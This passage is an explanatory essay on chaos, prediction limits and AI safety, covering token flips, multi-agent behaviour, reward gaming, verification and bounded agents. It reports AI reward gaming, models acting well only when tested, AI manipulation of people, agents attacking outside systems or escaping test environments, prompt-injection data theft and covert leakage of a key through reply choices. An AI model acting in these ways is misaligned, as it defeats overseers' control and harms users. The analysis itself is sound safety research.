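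These jumps affect the text when two words are almost equally likely to come next. Islam and colleagues adjusted one prompt until its top two candidates were nearly tied, then tried a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. About 16 per cent of neighbouring points on the grid gave different words.

Islam and colleagues call the middle range chaotic, but in a weaker sense than weather is chaotic, because a prompt passes through a fixed number of layers and errors can't keep growing indefinitely. The rates of change are enormous mainly because they divide a small jump by a far smaller step. One model's outputs never moved by more than 0.0004. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains many failures of multi-agent systems, but they didn't test any such system.

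Averaging many runs with small added noise recovered the model's true sensitivity. This helps researchers measure a model, but it can't predict which of two tied words the model will choose. That limit is again practical, because engineers can keep the order of every sum the same, as Shimao and colleagues did in effect when they got identical reruns.

### When two chains of thought part

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering feeds each word back into itself, so a difference in one word can affect everything that follows. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this process in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They changed the representation of a prompt very slightly, had the model always pick the most likely next word, and compared the texts it produced with and without the change.

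In about 90 per cent of cases, the texts were identical at first. The difference was only in the model's internal numbers, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually it changed which of two words the model chose, and the texts then diverged quickly. Because the distance grew in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent, so they used the number of words before the texts first differed.

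They also limited how much of the preceding text the model could use. With a medium-sized window, the two texts often stayed the same because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before they separated. With a large window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts eventually separated.

The horizon formula therefore fits language models less well than the logistic map, where every error grows, however small. When a language model chooses the same word despite a small difference in its state, the choice erases part of that difference, so a small enough error may never affect the text. Jaca and colleagues found some other patterns that also occur in chaotic systems, such as irregular returns to similar states, but they tested only one model for them. Even if the behaviour resembles chaos, it doesn't impose a precision limit on forecasts, because the model's state has a finite number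 of digits and a forecaster can copy it exactly.

### Behaviour that appears only in company

*Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) examined the smallest possible group, two copies of one model. The model was GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters and predates the training that makes modern models follow instructions. A program classified each output as failed, D (a type of reply defined by the program's rules) or other.

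At the lower of two temperatures, a copy that worked alone produced outputs of type D in about 4 per cent of 200 rounds. When it received messages from a second copy that ignored its replies, its share rose to about 25 per cent, while the sender's stayed near 4 per cent. The results reversed when the copies switched roles, and both shares were high when each copy responded to the other. A recording of a third copy had about the same effect as a live sender, so the increase didn't require feedback between the two.

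The order of the messages could also matter. In one example, Li and colleagues sent five fixed questions, four about hurting people or oneself and one about vaccines. When the vaccine question came last, the receiver agreed that hurting people was fun and that vaccines were bad. When it came first, the receiver called the vaccine a good thing and answered each question about harm with one "yes" followed by a string of "no"s.

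As with Flint and colleagues' groups, testing a single agent would have given the wrong forecast. This too is a practical limit, because testing the two copies together, with the messages in the right order, would have predicted the outcome correctly. Li and colleagues didn't test larger models with safety training, which may behave quite differently.

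## Whether AI alignment needs perfect predictability

Researchers can test two copies of GPT-2 together before anyone relies on them, but they cannot test an AI system in every situation it will meet. Aligning the system therefore requires some confidence about how it will behave in untested situations. People who disagree about whether this is possible often have different kinds of prediction in mind.

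### Actions, outcomes and guarantees

Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of a bank account and tells it to pay the bills. The company might want to know the date and amount of every payment in advance. It might want to know only that the agent will pay all the bills by the end of the month. Or it might want a guarantee that the agent never sends more than 1,000 dollars in one payment without a manager's signature.

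Predicting an AI agent's exact actions and ensuring that it acts acceptably are separate demands. A company can be confident that an agent will pay its bills without knowing in what order. If the bank rejects any large payment that lacks a signature, the company is protected from such payments even if it can't predict any payment the agent will attempt. And a perfect list of the coming payments would not protect the company from a disastrous one it could not stop.

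### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A novice who watches a grandmaster play a beginner usually can't tell which move the grandmaster will choose. But the novice can be almost certain who will win. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated d points above an opponent scores on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap grows, the result becomes easier to predict, while the stronger player's moves presumably become harder for the weaker one to guess.

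According to Arbital, a website about AI alignment quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), when we consider a sufficiently intelligent program, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is for authors to imagine minds greater than their own. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that this makes intelligence unpredictable in a different way from noise.

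Forecasting the winner depends on two conditions that hold in most chess games but may not hold for an AI. First, the observer has to know what the player wants, since a grandmaster bribed to lose will probably lose. An AI's goal is often what is in doubt, and the inconsistent errors in the *Hot Mess* experiments suggest that some failures may not serve any steady goal. Second, skill has to decide the result. Skill doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin toss, and knowing that two equally strong grandmasters both want to win isn't enough to predict which of them will.

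Even a correct forecast of a game's winner may leave out what the observer cares about. A novice who expects a chess grandmaster to win doesn't know which pieces the grandmaster will sacrifice. Similarly, an AI that reliably reaches its goal may do harm along the way, and Yampolskiy argues that most paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. In a less familiar setting, an agent might win by using facts that its opponents haven't discovered, with a strategy they wouldn't recognise as a winning one. Arbital's contributors call this strong cognitive uncontainability, and they compare it to the tenth century trying to contain the twentieth. They add that people sometimes know a subject well enough to set limits on what any agent can do. We know enough chemistry, for example, to predict that even an arbitrarily clever agent can't turn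 lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions, whatever it tries.

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

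Yampolskiy's argument applies only to someone who predicts all the decisions by thought alone. A novice can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move gets the king out of check. A programmer who plays chess badly can run a copy of a chess program to learn the original's moves in advance, if the copy has the same inputs and random numbers. Yampolskiy also allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

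He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof alone doesn't establish this, because the bank can enforce its payment limit without predicting the agent's decisions. He also cites what Arbital calls Vinge's principle, that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do. The designer then needs another kind of evidence, which the proof doesn't rule out.

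### What a superintelligence could not foresee

Limits on prediction also apply to the AI. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. They compare three games. Most people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, it is possible to play far better than humans do, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns.

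AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story about superintelligence. An AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and the resulting chain of events ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through something chaotic at some point.

The human brain may be one such thing. AI Impacts estimates that when neural activity is chaotic, small differences in it typically grow substantially in less than a second. Even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would then soon stop matching the original, so a superintelligence couldn't choose its words by testing them on a simulation of its listener. Heninger and Johnson infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear, but accept that some human behaviour is clearly predictable.

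An AI doesn't need to simulate a person's brain to manipulate people. Suppose a message persuades one person in a hundred, independently of the others. If an AI sends it to a million people, it will persuade about 10,000, with a typical error of about 100, even if it doesn't know which people they will be. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that many people are already very good at manipulating others using only human intelligence. Studying the most capable human brainwashing would be an obvious way to test how far persuasion can go, but AI Impacts says it has not yet done this.

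Another objection is that the argument would also rule out human planning. If chaos is common and prevents the prediction that plans require, people should be unable to carry out plans either. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and survive in Antarctica. A defender of the argument could answer that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which leaves little for a superintelligence to discover. But chaos theory doesn't settle how many patterns remain, and this answer would also have to leave room for the progress that people still expect to make.

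A capable planner can also avoid depending on anything unpredictable. A person with a roof doesn't need to know whether it will rain next month to stay dry. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the plan succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If the planner can see each result and retry a failed step up to twice, the plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time, provided that the failures are independent and do no lasting damage. The AI in the story about the tone of voice needs every step to work the first time, but a competent AI would look for a plan that let it check results and retry.

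Chaos still restricts such an agent, because the agent has to keep observing and correcting. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that if an AI's influence over a person needed constant renewal, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the person's mind. Another reader pointed out that people who respond quickly can cancel a small push before it has a large effect. But they would need to notice the push and be free to respond.

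Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a more hopeful conclusion from a related argument. They proposed that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, so people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts considers their conclusion unlikely. If leaders also need charisma, for example, employers may accept less intelligence to get it, which would explain the data equally well. People are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

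AI Impacts gives three reasons why its own argument may be weaker than it appears: it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and they can sometimes control which chaotic pattern occurs. The argument therefore rules out certain elaborate schemes but doesn't usefully limit an AI's power in general. It also offers no reassurance about a well-meaning AI, which would be just as unable to foresee some of the harm it caused.

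### Goals that nobody can write down in full

Chaos might also make it harder to give an AI the right goal. This argument concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI system tries actions and learns to prefer those that score highly under a reward function, a rule that turns results into a score. It has three premises:

1. Complex systems have a finite prediction horizon, because small errors in the starting state grow.
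2. When a forecast fails, its makers often can't tell whether they left out an important variable or measured the starting state too roughly. They therefore can't be sure that they know every variable that matters to their goal.
3. An AI trained by reinforcement learning cares only about what its reward function includes, and may sacrifice anything the function leaves out.

On this view, designers can't write a complete reward function, and in practice any such AI will eventually game its goals by scoring highly in ways its designers didn't want. For example, an AI rewarded for its profits from trading in financial markets might adopt harmful strategies that nobody anticipated, because markets are so hard to predict.

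Controlling a system does not always require predicting it perfectly. A thermostat's owner can set it to 20 degrees without knowing the room's future temperatures, because the owner can specify exactly what matters.

One can also judge an AI by its decision rule instead of by its results. An agent is then aligned if it does what we would want done, given only what it knew. Similarly, a doctor who chooses a drug well doesn't have the wrong goal just because it causes an allergic reaction that no test could have revealed. By this standard, designers don't have to specify the right action for every possible future, and an honest mistake in a chaotic market isn't a failure of alignment.

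Better forecasts wouldn't stop an AI from gaming its goals either. Even if everyone could predict markets and the weather perfectly, though not an AI's own choices, the agent with the bank account could still get around its per-payment limit by making 50 payments of 999 dollars. The payments would obey the rule but defeat its purpose, because the rule was badly written.

Supporters of the argument can accept much of this, but they answer that the thermostat works only because its owner can describe the goal clearly. The designers of a general-purpose AI may not be able to do that if they can't identify which variables matter. In the supporters' view, solving the problem of chaos is necessary but not sufficient to prevent gaming.

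The thermostat shows that it isn't necessary for every goal. For more ambitious goals, much depends on how soon the results arrive. Designers can reward a result they can observe without having forecast it. If they care about the health of today's children 30 years from now, however, they have to reward something they can measure sooner, and poor forecasts may lead them to choose badly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that even a measure that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once an AI optimises it. (This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.)

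To game its reward, an AI has to find actions that reliably score well without serving the real goal. If a consequence is so chaotic that no action makes it more likely than any other, training can't teach the AI to cause it or avoid it. Chaos is therefore a good reason to expect accidents, but on its own a weaker reason to expect gaming.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

AI systems that developers have aligned individually might still do harm as a group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists factors that make them more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market. One filling station's pricing program might look harmless if it were tested in isolation.

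A guarantee about each member of a group doesn't necessarily hold for the group as a whole. Suppose two programs each control a heater, and engineers have proved that neither program ever lets its heater draw more than 10 amps. If both heaters are on a circuit that can carry only 16 amps, they can overload it while each stays within its limit. The overload is easy to predict. The engineers proved a limit for each heater when safety depended on the total, and a limit of eight amps each would solve the problem.

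The total is harder to bound when agents respond to one another. Eight traffic services can together make a forecast swing by larger and larger amounts, even if any one of them would be stable alone, and a committee of language models may change its decision when someone rewords the question. But researchers found these failures by analysing or testing whole groups, so the failures are mostly practical limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked an outside company during a security test. This suggests that OpenAI had not foreseen the attack, but not that it was impossible to foresee.

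### Proving safety in a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed-safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it won't.

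The AI can be a black box, as long as its outputs have to pass a verifier. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the verifier can reject any output it fails to prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaos makes a sufficiently accurate world model impossible. They answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, and the logistic map at r = 4 shows how this can work. Suppose x must stay below 0.95, and a sensor accurate to within 0.001 measures it as 0.1. A verifier can carry forward the whole range of possible values instead of a single forecast, and so prove that x will stay below 0.95 for the next five steps. At the sixth step x could be anywhere between about 0.925 and 0.996, so the proof fails.

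If the sensor takes a new reading before the sixth step, the verifier can start again. In the same way, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and renewing its permission only if the verifier approves the next period. Otherwise the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This works only if the system can reach a safe mode in time. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup controller.

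Shorter periods also limit the damage from a faulty model. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Someone still has to establish ε, and for a situation that has never arisen, the figure may be little more than a guess.

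To cover human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list things each person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. This also deals with the driver who hears a forecast on the radio and always takes the other road. The model can allow for both roads, and if each has room for every car, a verifier can prove that neither will overflow. This guarantee avoids a logical limit because it holds whichever road the driver takes. However, a verifier may be able to prove very little from a broad model. If the model allows an employee to do anything, including giving away the passwords, no verifier can prove that the passwords will stay secret.

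Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about chaos more boldly, pointing out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for such plans, people can also build sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful one. An AI might also do serious harm by accident, without any reliable plan.

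They add that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world accurately enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats to worry about.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, similarly argues that formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had such rules, it would be hard to obtain accurate enough models and data about the real world. He therefore doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future.

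Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have a complete theory of the fundamental laws behind everyday experience, and that engineers have formal models and design rules based on it. He added that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones with verification in mind.

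Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that complete laws of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells. Another commenter found a similar problem in software. Programmers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that concerns only the program's behaviour. It would be far harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking requests never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

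AI may make proofs much easier to write, which would remove a practical limit, but somebody would still have to choose the right property and supply a true model. Omohundro said in the same discussion that he aimed to protect infrastructure, such as cryptographic keys and the hardware that AI runs on. Guarantees of this kind depend on relatively few facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine couldn't make those pathogens whatever an AI asked it to do, but it might still make a dangerous one that nobody had listed.

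### Arguing that a system is safe enough

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers can base the argument on tests, proofs, safeguards or a combination of these, so a proof is not required. Because "acceptably safe" allows for some remaining risk, safety engineers can work with failure rates instead of predicting individual failures. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

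Showing that a system is safe through tests alone can require a great deal of data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test, assuming failures are independent. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

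A second safeguard can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of dangerous inputs and fail independently, only 0.01 per cent will get past both. But if half of each detector's misses come from a shared flaw, about 0.5 per cent will get past both, or 50 times as many. Detectors that run on the same AI model could easily share such a flaw.

The statistics may also change after deployment. People might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so the cars' presence would make traffic different from the traffic in which engineers tested them. Morgenstern described the same effect for published forecasts. Developers can monitor the change and update the safety case, but updates may come too late if a single failure could be catastrophic.

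Developers also can't learn much from testing an AI that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. This might be a practical limit rather than a theoretical one if developers could learn to read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, and it isn't caused by chaos.

### Agents with limited powers

Developers can also restrict what each agent can do. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend replacing one very capable AI with a group of specialised agents that have limited abilities, information and permissions. They warn, for example, against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once. Such an agent might read malicious instructions on a web page and send the private data to an attacker. Blocking its outside communication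 would prevent it from sending the data out directly, whatever it reads.

Splitting these powers among several agents isn't enough if the agents can pass data to one another. A designer can map the permitted connections and easily check, even for a large group, whether any route leads from the private data to the outside. But useful work often requires such a route, and even a tightly restricted one can leak a secret. If an agent with access to the data must choose each reply from a list of 16, each reply can carry four bits, so 32 replies are enough to reveal a 128-bit cryptographic key.

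Restricting what an AI system can do can still block many harmful actions that nobody predicted. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. Engineers don't need to predict the model's next action to use such controls, but they do need to find the ways out of the restricted environment before the model does.

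Hyland and colleagues say that a narrow agent can be easier to understand and predict than a large general one. They acknowledge that a group of such agents can still behave chaotically or in ways that none of its members do, and may be harder to predict than a single model. They still think such a group is easier to govern, because people can read the messages between agents but can't easily interpret a large model's internal calculations. That holds only if the messages mean what they appear to mean and the people or programs reading them respond quickly enough, since delayed corrections can make a group less stable.

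Someone or something also has to divide the work among the agents. A single coordinator that sees all the information and can give any order brings back the risks of the single powerful AI that the group replaced. Hyland and colleagues would limit the coordinators too, have them check one another, and refer dangerous decisions to people or certified systems. They concede that tasks such as open-ended scientific research may be hard to divide this way and may sometimes need a more general agent.
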